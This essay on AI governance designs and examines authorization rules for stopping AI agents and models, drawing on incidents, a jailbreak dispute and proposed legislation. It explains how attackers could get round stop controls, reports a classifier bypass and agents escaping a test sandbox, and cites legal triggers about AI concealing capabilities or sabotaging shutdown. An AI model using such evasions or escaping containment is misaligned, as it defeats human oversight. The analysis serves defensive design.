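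When a stop is justified, staged execution lets harm continue during the waits between stages. Suppose faulty agents are spread evenly across a service, and a company stops 1% of them, waits five minutes, stops 10% in total, waits five more minutes and stops the rest. The two waits allow $945,000 of harm if the agents together do $100,000 of harm a minute, but only $945 if they do $100 a minute. The company could make staged execution the default and let the signers of an urgent order choose an immediate stop.

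The health check that triggers the automatic reversal should count only new failures among customers and agents that the order does not name. A stop is supposed to make its targets fail, so a check that also counted those failures would switch the dangerous agents back on.

### Splitting one wide stop into many

A thief with a stolen key, an angry employee or a manager who can't reach the other signers may want to stop more of a service than one person is authorized to stop. Suppose an AI company has 2,000 customers. Any one of its six on-call engineers can stop service to a single customer, but stopping the whole service takes five of nine senior signers. An engineer acting alone could still stop the whole service by writing a script that issues 2,000 orders, one for each customer. Each order is valid, so a program that checks orders one at a time will approve them all.

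A cumulative limit prevents this. Suppose single signers can together stop no more than 20 of the 2,000 customers (1%) in any 60 minutes. A thief who uses a stolen key from 2 a.m. until someone notices just before 5 a.m. can stop 60 customers instead of 2,000. Stopping all 2,000 would take more than four days. If each stop also expires after four hours, and an extension counts as a new order, single-signer orders can keep no more than 80 customers offline at once.

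The 60 minutes should run from each order, not from the start of the hour. If the count reset at 3:00, the thief could stop 20 customers at 2:59 and another 20 at 3:00. The 1% also needs a stable base. If free trial accounts count as customers, someone who registers 10,000 of them raises the limit from 20 to 120. The company could avoid this by counting only paying customers and updating the number once a month.

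Even with a stable base, a thief could choose the 20 customers who would suffer most. If all 20 were hospitals with a C of $43,000 each, the total would be $860,000, whereas 20 customers with a C of $500 each would total $10,000. The company therefore needs to limit total C too. The program could add the C of each new order to the C of the orders that the same people approved in the last hour, then assign a tier based on the total. The sample policy sends orders with a C above $30,000 to tier 3. If two signers had stopped customers with a combined C of $28,000 within the last hour, stopping another with a C of $4,000 would need tier-3 approval.

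Adding up the harm from each stop separately can underestimate the total. A hospital that loses its drug-checking agent can send ambulances to the hospital across town, but not if that hospital loses its agent on the same night. A company that knows which customers act as each other's fallback can require a higher tier of authorization to stop their agents together.

Someone could also split an order on one rung of the ladder into smaller orders on a lower rung. An engineer allowed to stop one agent at a time could stop all of a customer's agents without issuing a customer stop. The sample policy would miss this because its cumulative limit counts only customer stops. A better program would check how much of each customer's service is still running after every order. It could, for example, require the approvals for a customer stop once more than half of a customer's agents were stopped.

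### When the limit blocks a justified stop

Cumulative limits can also slow an honest response. Suppose a bad update makes the agents of 300 customers pay refunds to the wrong people, costing each customer $500 an hour. If the program simply refuses orders above the limit, the engineers can stop the agents of 20 customers at once and 20 more each hour. They reach the last 20 after 14 hours, and the delay costs customers $1.05 million.

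If the 21st order goes to the five senior signers instead, and they take an hour to approve a stop for everyone else, the delay costs $140,000. A cumulative limit should therefore send further orders to a higher tier of signers instead of blocking them. The company can shorten that hour by alerting the senior signers at the tenth stop, so they are already awake when the limit is reached. Engineers may at first see only a run of separate complaints, but once they realize the faults have a common cause, they should also draft a single order for all 300 customers.

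A thief running an agent that steals data could deliberately use up the limit on single-signer stops to keep the agent from being stopped. Suppose he uses a stolen key to stop 20 small customers. When an engineer notices the data theft a few minutes later, no single-signer stops remain. The engineer can still go to the senior signers, but the agent keeps stealing data until they act.

If the company restores the allowance as soon as somebody lifts the 20 wrongful stops, and the thief can lift them himself, he can stop another 20 customers and repeat this all night. A different signer should have to confirm that the stops were wrongful before the allowance returns.

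### Whose stops count towards the limit

The damage a thief can do with a limit of 20 depends on whether the company counts stops by signer, by team or across the fleet (everything the company runs). The table assumes the six engineers work in two teams of three.

| Limit per hour | Customers a thief can stop with one key | Customers a thief can stop with all six keys | Engineers who can lose their allowance to one stolen key |
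|---|---|---|---|
| 20 for each signer | 20 | 120 | 1 |
| 20 for each team | 20 | 40 | 3 |
| 20 across the fleet | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| 5 for each signer and 20 across the fleet | 5 | 20 | 1 |

The combined limit protects best against a thief, who would need four keys to use up the whole fleet's allowance. But an honest engineer working alone at night can stop only five customers before having to wake somebody. The company could give the on-duty engineer a larger share and off-duty engineers a smaller one. A team limit is worth adding when three people share a manager or a login system, because the same pressure or theft could then affect all of them.

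Requiring several signers for each order makes these limits tighter than they look. In the sample policy, each signer can help stop five customers in 24 hours, and every customer stop needs one incident lead and one member of the security staff. There are only two security staff, so the signers can stop at most ten customers a day at tier 2. The eleventh goes to tier 3, even though the three incident leads could still help stop five more.

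A fleet limit works only if every gateway uses the same count. If the gateways in Europe and America keep separate counts, a thief can stop 20 customers through each. The shared counter must also process one order at a time. Otherwise, if two orders arrive at the same instant with 19 stops already used, both gateways may read "19" and go ahead.

A shared counter can fail in an emergency. The company could then refuse all single-signer stops or let them through uncounted, but neither option is attractive. As a compromise, it could reserve a few stops for each region to use without reaching the counter. With three regions and two reserved stops each, the central counter would allow 14 stops an hour instead of 20, so the total would stay the same.

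### Target groups that change

An order may identify its targets by a pattern or a label instead of listing them. This saves time but can widen the order by accident or on purpose. For example, an engineer might write "4471*", where the asterisk stands for any ending, to cover accounts 4471-A and 4471-B. The pattern also matches every account of customer 44710. An empty filter can be worse, because in some programs it matches everything.

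The checking program described earlier turns the pattern into an exact list for the signers to approve, but signers won't carefully read 900 names at three in the morning. The program should show them the total first, then the customers with the highest C and any targets that don't resemble the rest. A signer who expects two accounts and sees 900 can reject the order without reading further.

When a stop order covers agents by label, anyone who can edit labels can change which agents it stops. Suppose a company stops all agents labelled "experimental" every Friday evening. An employee with no authority to stop agents could still get a hospital's agent stopped by labelling it "experimental". The same employee could keep a dangerous agent running by removing its label. Adding an agent to the labelled group should need the same approval as stopping that agent directly, and the program should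 notify the signers of any agent that has recently left the group.

A group can also grow after the signers have approved the order. Suppose they approve a four-hour stop for 12 agents that issue refunds. If the order covers only the original 12, a faulty agent can start a new copy that the order doesn't cover. If the order covers every agent that joins the group during those four hours, someone could add 400 healthy agents and stop them all.

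A cap on the number of targets limits this growth, but the program can also check where a new member came from. The order could automatically cover anything that copies and sub-agents do with credentials derived from one of the original 12, while any agent that a person adds to the group would need new approval.

### Edits to the policy and its data

Under the sample policy, seven of the nine senior signers must approve any change to the rules. This protects the text of the policy but not the facts it relies on. A stop order affecting the hospital falls in tier 3 because the hospital's C is $43,000. An employee can move the order to tier 2 by changing that figure to $900 in the customer records. Someone could get a similar result by adding a friend to the list of incident leads or by changing the program that counts previous stops.

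One person could make routine corrections to customer records, since requiring seven senior signatures for each would be excessive. Any edit that changed a tier would need a second approval and take effect a day later. Until then, the program would use whichever of the old and new values gave the higher tier. Changes to the list of signers or the program's own code are less frequent and can do more damage, so they should have the same protection as changes to the policy itself.

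Changing how many signers a stop order needs can do harm in either direction. Reducing a 3-of-6 rule to 1-of-6 lets one thief stop a region, while raising it to 6-of-6 lets one absent signer block a stop. Someone who wants to keep a dangerous agent running would raise the number and could present the change as extra caution. A company that lets people tighten the rules quickly and loosen them slowly, as it might for payments, would make that change easier.

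Changes in both directions should therefore wait, and each pending order should stay under the policy version it names, as order 917 does with policy 12. The delay becomes dangerous if the current rule turns out to be unworkable in an emergency, for instance because two required signers have left the company. In that case, the senior signers could approve the one stop they need and wait until the next day to change the rule.

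### Services that issue stops for other people

Some companies will want an automated service to stop agents at night or in response to alarms. The service may need broad authority because nobody knows in advance which customer will have a problem. Suppose a support worker is authorized to end single sessions but not to stop all of a customer's agents. She asks the service to stop customer 4471's agents, and it signs the order with its own credential. That credential is valid, so the checking program carries out the order.

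Security engineers call such a service a "confused deputy", because it uses its own authority to do something that its caller is not allowed to do. Atlassian's deletion had a similar weakness. The requesters wanted to remove an add-on, but the program acted with authority to delete whole sites. If the request had carried permission to remove only that add-on, the program would have rejected the site identifiers.

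To prevent this, the service should pass on the caller's credential with every request, and the checking program should allow only what both the caller and the service may do. The support worker could then use the service to end sessions, while two authorized signers could use it to stop a customer. Each stop should also count towards the caller's cumulative limit. Otherwise the service would need a limit high enough for all its users combined, and any one of them could use it up.

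The support worker may still be the first person to notice that 4471's agents are paying refunds to the wrong people. Rejecting her request outright prevents a misuse of authority but may delay a necessary stop. The service should instead forward the request and her explanation to the on-call signers.

An alarm has no human caller to check, so anyone who can trigger a false alarm can in effect order a stop. For example, a competitor might send an agent unusual requests that make the agent appear to be attacking another system. The company can limit the damage by letting the service pause one agent for 30 minutes in response to an alarm alone and requiring a person to authorize any longer or wider stop. If the service is itself an AI agent that reads emails or support tickets, a misleading message could also cause it to issue a stop. Such a service could still draft an order, but a person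 should sign it.

### The device wipe at Stryker

On 11 March 2026 an attacker erased computers across Stryker, an American maker of surgical equipment, implants and hospital beds. The attack disabled laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers. In a letter to customers, Stryker (2026) confirmed that the attacker had wiped them with Microsoft Intune, a legitimate program for managing a company's devices remotely. Companies normally use remote wiping to protect data when someone loses a laptop or leaves the firm.

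The confirmed number is 40,000 laptops, which Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, gave investors on 30 April (*Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). He also mentioned people's phones but gave no total for all devices. Larger totals have weaker evidence behind them. Security Affairs' *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* repeats one from an anonymous source, and Whooley (2026) reports another that the attackers claimed.

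Lobo said Stryker could not make products for almost three weeks. The company also postponed some operations that needed personalized implants because shipments were late. An analyst quoted by Healthcare Dive put Stryker's organic sales for the quarter about $317 million below expectations, but the company expected to make up most of the lost sales later in the year. Medical devices already in hospitals kept working because they did not depend on the systems the attacker reached.

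Stryker at first said that it had found no malware, which made the attack look like a pure misuse of administrative power. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) reported on 23 March that investigators had since found that the attacker used a malicious file to run commands and hide activity in its systems, although the file could not spread. Requiring a second approval for wipes might have blocked the most destructive step, but it would not have removed the attacker.

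A week after the attack, the U.S. government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), advised organizations to give each administrative role only the actions it needs and to limit which users and devices those actions can affect. It also advised requiring a second administrator account's approval for high-impact actions such as wiping devices, and for changes to scripts, configurations and the permissions of administrative roles. If permission changes didn't need approval, an attacker with one powerful account might give another account the right to approve the wipe.

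An attacker who controls two administrator accounts can use one to approve a request from the other, so the accounts should belong to different people who log in from different devices. CISA also recommends the same single extra approval whether an administrator wants to wipe one laptop or 40,000. An organization could instead let one administrator wipe a single stolen laptop immediately, require a second administrator's approval for a small batch, and send anything larger to senior staff.

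With a cumulative limit of 1% an hour, and assuming those 40,000 laptops were Stryker's entire stock, one compromised administrator could have wiped 400 in an hour and 1,200 in three. That would still have been a serious attack, but most employees could have kept working. The company could also borrow Atlassian's idea of a delay by locking laptops at first and erasing them a day later. Someone who loses a laptop full of patient records may reasonably want it erased at once, but lost laptops can't plausibly explain a thousand requests in one morning.

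Extra approvals can also block a stop order if the attack disables the signers' devices. A security officer whose phone has been erased can't use it to approve an order that would lock the attacker out. Amazon had a milder version of this problem in 2017, when AWS could not update its service-status page for two hours because the editing tool relied on S3, which was down. During both of Cloudflare's outages, its security controls kept staff from tools they needed to fix the fault, and only a handful of people had emergency access.

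Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorize staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised emergency procedures in April 2026. An AI company could similarly give its signers devices that the ordinary management system cannot wipe, and run its approval program on servers that a regional stop does not reach. Each backup is another credential that someone could steal, so it should carry the same cumulative limits as the signers' ordinary credentials.

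## When a government orders the stop

A government can order a stop, but it usually can't carry one out, because a company holds the keys and runs the gateways. The order has to name something that the company can separate from everything else it runs. In June 2026 a US government order named foreign nationals as a group, but Anthropic could not tell them apart from its other users.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

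Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both ran on the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was available to the public, with classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests) as a safeguard. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations that defend computer systems.

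Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received a directive from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing either model. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

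The table follows the timeline in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public (Fable 5) and trusted partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | The government issued its directive | Nobody |
| 26 June | The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations | Those organizations |
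| 30 June | The government lifted the controls on both models | Those organizations, until the next day |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide | The public (Fable 5) and approved partners (Mythos 5) |

The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way to phrase requests so that Fable 5 identified software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the bypass was serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable, and that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model and used export controls only after the company refused.

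Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. It later gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, and all produced the same demonstration. It also argued that if governments recalled models over bypasses this narrow, no company could release a new one.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about D, the expected harm of failing to stop in time. If an attacker can get the same code from a model that stays online, withdrawing Fable 5 prevents little harm, however dangerous the code is. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and the government did not publish its evidence, so an outsider can't settle the question. C, the harm of a wrongful stop, was easier to see, since hundreds of millions of people had access to the model.

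The eventual fix had a much smaller scope than the withdrawal. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The government could have ordered Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to the older model until the new classifier was ready. That order would have inconvenienced programmers but left Fable 5 available to everyone else. It might not have satisfied officials who believed that users could get around any filter.

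#### The scope that Anthropic could carry out

The directive should have gone to whoever had authority over a worldwide withdrawal, because that was the stop it would actually cause. The same reasoning applies to a session stop that takes a whole customer offline. A company could help by stating, before an order takes effect, the narrowest stop it can carry out.

A company that wants to keep its model online has a reason to exaggerate how hard it is to separate users, so the government would need evidence from earlier tests. Better separation can also be undesirable. To exclude foreign nationals reliably, Anthropic would presumably have had to collect identity documents from its users, and many people would not want to show a passport for routine tasks such as editing a spreadsheet. Partners were easier to separate, and named US organizations were the first to regain access.

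Rozenshtein points out that controls like the ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. A stop order should normally exempt the people repairing the system, with supervision if necessary.

#### A power written for exports

Neither side has published the directive's legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which let it send a company a letter imposing a license requirement immediately, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time it had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law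 did not cover it.

The export rules let one department choose the scope, the evidence and the end date, and no separate law covered AI stops. Perez notes that an executive order signed shortly before the directive expressly did not authorize requiring government approval of new models. Yet when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

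A government can also delay a model without issuing an order. In the same month, OpenAI postponed releasing GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. According to Perez, the company complied under protest, and the request was based on voluntary agreements. No one formally signs a request like this, and the company has no order to appeal.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) links the bill to OpenAI's admission that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the sponsor's copy of the bill is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure.

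The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing, priced at market rates for cloud services. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and together with its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

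The bill would not normally cover a car-rental chain that builds a booking agent on someone else's model. The government could order the model's provider to end the chain's access, but could not order the chain to shut down its own agent.

#### What would allow an order

The Secretary could order a stop after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of four events would qualify:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
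- the system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from monitoring or from a shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The fourth event makes the numerical thresholds in the second less restrictive than they look. The loss at PocketOS was presumably far below $100 million, but a Secretary could argue that the agent had acted against its instructions in a "high-stakes context", which the bill does not define. The company could answer that the agent had guessed wrong rather than pursued a goal, and a judge would have to decide, perhaps months later.

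None of the four events clearly fits the Fable 5 dispute. A person who tricks a model into writing dangerous code is pursuing his own goal, and nobody had shown that the bypass caused large losses. The bill would probably not have authorized the June stop, but it would not have prevented it either, because it does not change the export rules. A law with strict conditions protects very little if officials can use a less strict law instead.

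The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case, because it grew out of a test and the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that the test effectively ended once the agents left their sandboxes. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the exclusion to events whose effects stay inside the test environment.

The emergency power also applies only after an incident has happened, although the Department of Homeland Security would have to consider gradual measures for a "credible risk" of one when writing its rules. To use the power when a company reports that its agents are about to reach a power grid, the Secretary might have to find that some other incident had already happened.

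#### One official for every scope

The bill calls for rules requiring companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary could order any of these actions. The department would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system, disable one of its capabilities, or move work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

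The same official would decide at every scope, from one account to an entire model. The Secretary, acting through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would always have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could block the order. A wider order would need a stronger justification but no additional approval, because the action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

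That test considers the danger from the AI system but not the harm of stopping it. If an agent has caused $100 million of damage and is still running, a full shutdown may count as proportionate to the incident even if 400 hospitals use the same model to check drug orders. The department would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it wrote its general rules, but the emergency clause does not repeat that requirement. Congress could add the expected harm of the stop to the proportionality test without requiring another signature.

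#### After the order

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify affected users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance, for example by inspecting the company's premises, and report to Congress.

The company has 48 hours after receiving the order to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company can also petition a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, no expiry date for the order and no conditions for restarting the system, so a stop that began by mistake could continue because nobody ended it.

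The penalty for disobeying an emergency order is up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. That would be severe for a company just above the revenue threshold, earning about $1.4 million a day from the technology. But a company that earns $20 billion a year from its model takes in about $55 million a day, so it could lose more revenue by obeying a full shutdown than it would pay for ignoring one. The department can also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would probably matter more to such a company than the fine.

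By 5 October, at least eleven other members, two of them Republicans, had joined Lieu in sponsoring the bill, and it had received no roll-call vote, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. It was still in committee in late November.

### Laws that change the authority with the scope

US securities law has long required different authorization for a narrow stop and a wide one. Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspend trading without a prior hearing, in two ways:

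| | One security | All trading on an exchange, or in the market generally |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorizes it | The SEC | The SEC, after the President states that he does not disapprove |
| Longest suspension | 10 business days | 90 calendar days |
| Legal test | The public interest and the protection of investors require it | The same |
| Can the President end it early? | Not under this section | Yes |

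This is almost the reverse of H.R. 9917. The legal test stays the same as the stop widens, but a second authority must approve it. In quorum terms, the President must sign the wide stop. If he can't be reached, it doesn't take effect, because his silence doesn't count as approval.

The section reduces the danger of a late stop by giving the SEC a separate emergency power. The SEC can impose or suspend market rules by itself for up to ten business days, and can extend the order to a total of 30 calendar days if the emergency continues. The President may end such an order too.

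The ten-day limit on suspending trading in one security works only if the SEC cannot keep renewing the suspension. In the 1970s the SEC suspended trading in shares of Canadian Javelin for more than a year by issuing one short order after another. The US Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that the law did not allow this when circumstances had not changed. A law on AI stops should similarly require new evidence, or approval from a higher authority, before an official can repeat an expired order.

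The comparison has limits, because a ten-business-day stop that is short for a stock may be far too long for a hospital. An investor whose shares stop trading still owns them, and often has other investments. A hospital can't postpone two weeks of drug checks until the agent is running again.

#### National and Union-wide measures in Europe

Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the procedure for stopping an AI system depends partly on which countries the stop covers. Suppose French officials find that an AI system for screening job applicants is dangerous, and its provider doesn't correct the fault within the time they set. Under Article 79, they can provisionally restrict the system or withdraw it from the French market, and they must notify the European Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the law treats the French measure as justified, and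 the other countries must take suitable measures too.

If a member state or the Commission does object, the Commission decides under Article 81 within six months of the French notification. If it supports France, every member state must act against the system. If it doesn't, France must withdraw its measure. For AI practices that the Act bans outright, the deadline for objections is 30 days and the deadline for the Commission's decision is 60.

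One country can order a stop within its own borders by itself. The stop extends across the Union if the other countries don't object or if the Commission approves it, whereas the provisional stops some blockchains use lapse unless they are confirmed. This process may suit a system for screening job applicants, which can do harm slowly over months, but it would be far too slow for the agents that took over Hugging Face's systems in half a day.

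A different procedure applies to general-purpose models, which companies can build into many products. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. Perez notes that this is the only binding provision in his survey that applies to the model underlying these products.

Withdrawing a product from the market is also different from halting one already in operation. Once the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, a company using such a system will have to suspend it if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. The people overseeing the system must also have a stop button or something similar. But, as Perez points out, the Act gives no public authority the power to order a company to stop using a system. A French official could end sales of the screening system while an employer's installed copy went on rejecting applicants.

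#### California's vetoed clause on infrastructure

California's S.B. 1047 would have left the shutdown to the developer. Before training a covered model, the developer would have needed the ability to enact a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and the operation of the model and its modified versions under the developer's control. When enacting one, the developer would have had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

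Unlike the emergency power in H.R. 9917, this clause required somebody to think about the harm of the stop at the moment of stopping. But it did not require the developer to consult a hospital or power company, or to wait for anyone's approval. A developer that had never asked its customers about their fallbacks would have had little to take into account. The clause would work better if infrastructure operators had to tell the developer in advance which services need notice and how long they could manage without them.

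### When nobody has authority to stop a system

Who must approve a wide stop matters only if someone has the power to order one. Seven of the forty AI governance instruments in Perez's survey have binding stop requirements: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on AI. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The other four restrict a service or its use, for example by suspending the service or revoking a licensee's right to use the system.

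Perez's count excludes provisions that suspend one user and leave the system running for everyone else. Two of these are in Chinese measures that he counted for their wider powers. He also excluded laws on existing activities that now use AI, such as driving. So the survey is better evidence that governments lack general powers over AI systems than that they can't stop a particular user or car.

Perez's study of reported incidents suggests that missing authority is a larger problem than a badly chosen quorum. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents. Perez judged that an available stop went unused in 340 of those. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible if the missing legal authority or technology had existed.

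| How independently the system acted | Legal or institutional authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| It produced an output for a person to use | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| It assisted a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| It acted over several steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 | 14% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

The risk-scoring program COMPAS is an example of the first kind of gap. Courts in several American jurisdictions used its predictions of reoffending in bail and sentencing decisions. People documented and litigated its errors and racial bias for years, but no institution had the job of suspending it, so there was no stop order for anyone to authorize.

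The pattern reverses for agentic systems. The technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases, so a law that named the right official would have helped in few of them. But the sample is small, and of those 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. The figures are therefore weak evidence about agents that manage bookings or attack servers.

The study has other weaknesses. The two language models that classified the incidents agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but on whether a stop would have been feasible in only 60%. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had set in advance, and examined the hardest cases himself. The study has no agreement figure for the choice between missing law and missing technology.

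That choice depends heavily on how one classifies deepfakes and other AI-generated material spread online. Perez counted these as legal gaps, reasoning that victims mainly lacked a remedy that works across borders, but acknowledged that nobody can reliably screen such material beforehand. As an extreme test, if all 236 legal gaps involving informational harm were reclassified as technical, the totals would be 270 legal and 362 technical, and the main finding would reverse. This test overstates the problem because not all of those cases involve deepfakes, but it shows that the finding is sensitive to one coding rule.

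Most stops came from institutions. Companies withdrew systems in 76 cases, agencies ordered stops in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34. Built-in technical cutoffs accounted for only 32. Perez did not record how many people had to approve each stop, so his study can't show whether wider stops needed approval from more people or took longer because of it.

### Who should decide

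In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a supporter argues that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. The case for giving the decision to government is strongest when a company profits from a system that harms other people. An official with the same information as OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June might also have advised against stopping the agents, but would not have had to worry about delaying OpenAI's research.

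Giving the power to one official at least makes it clear who has to act. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by itself in March 2019, after two crashes. Perez calls this the most consequential agency stop in his records. But an agency with clear authority can still wait too long for better evidence. The agency's order came three days after the second crash, when many other countries had already grounded the aircraft.

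According to the summary of *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier object that the proposals are dangerously vague about who orders a stop, what it shuts off and when it is justified. H.R. 9917 answers the first question by giving the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The objection is stronger on the other two, because the same broad triggers can support anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown.

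Some critics think the ability to shut down a model is itself dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes that case in its title. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* warns that compulsory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip, which the US government proposed in 1993, would have encrypted people's calls but let the government decrypt them by combining two halves of a key, each held by a different federal agency. In 1994 Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the government's access while still using the encryption. This 2-of-2 quorum did not make the design secure or persuade the public to accept it.

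The comparison is weaker than it first seems, because H.R. 9917 would not give the government a key. Officials would send an order, and the company would carry it out. Anthropic was already able to withdraw two models within hours in June, before the bill was introduced. The critics' warning would matter more if the department's rules required a remote switch, or made companies connect hospitals and power plants to a shutdown system they had kept separate. Either design would give attackers a new target, and Congress could rule out both in the bill.

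Political abuse is harder to guard against. Rozenshtein notes that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic before the June directive, that the company was fighting the blacklisting in court, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive. None of this proves the order was a punishment, and the Amazon report gave officials a separate reason to act. But users could not rule out a political motive when the government kept its evidence secret and set its own conditions for lifting the order.

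Consulting two more cabinet-level officials, or even requiring their approval, would do little about this, because they all work for the same President, who can pressure them as a manager can pressure three signers who report to him. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against political favoritism. Perez also wants supervising authorities and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to the evidence. An assessor can be wrong or slow, but one official would find it harder to invent an emergency if someone outside the government had to examine the logs.

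A judge could provide the second approval for a wide stop. American courts have issued emergency orders against botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Perez warns that harm continues while investigators detect the threat, find a way to disrupt it and get a court order. For an AI system that spreads within hours, the Secretary could start the stop alone and seek a judge's approval within perhaps three days. A judge can't easily tell whether a model is dangerous, but can check whether the Secretary has evidence, whether the company could carry out a narrower stop, and whether someone has asked the hospitals what they would lose.
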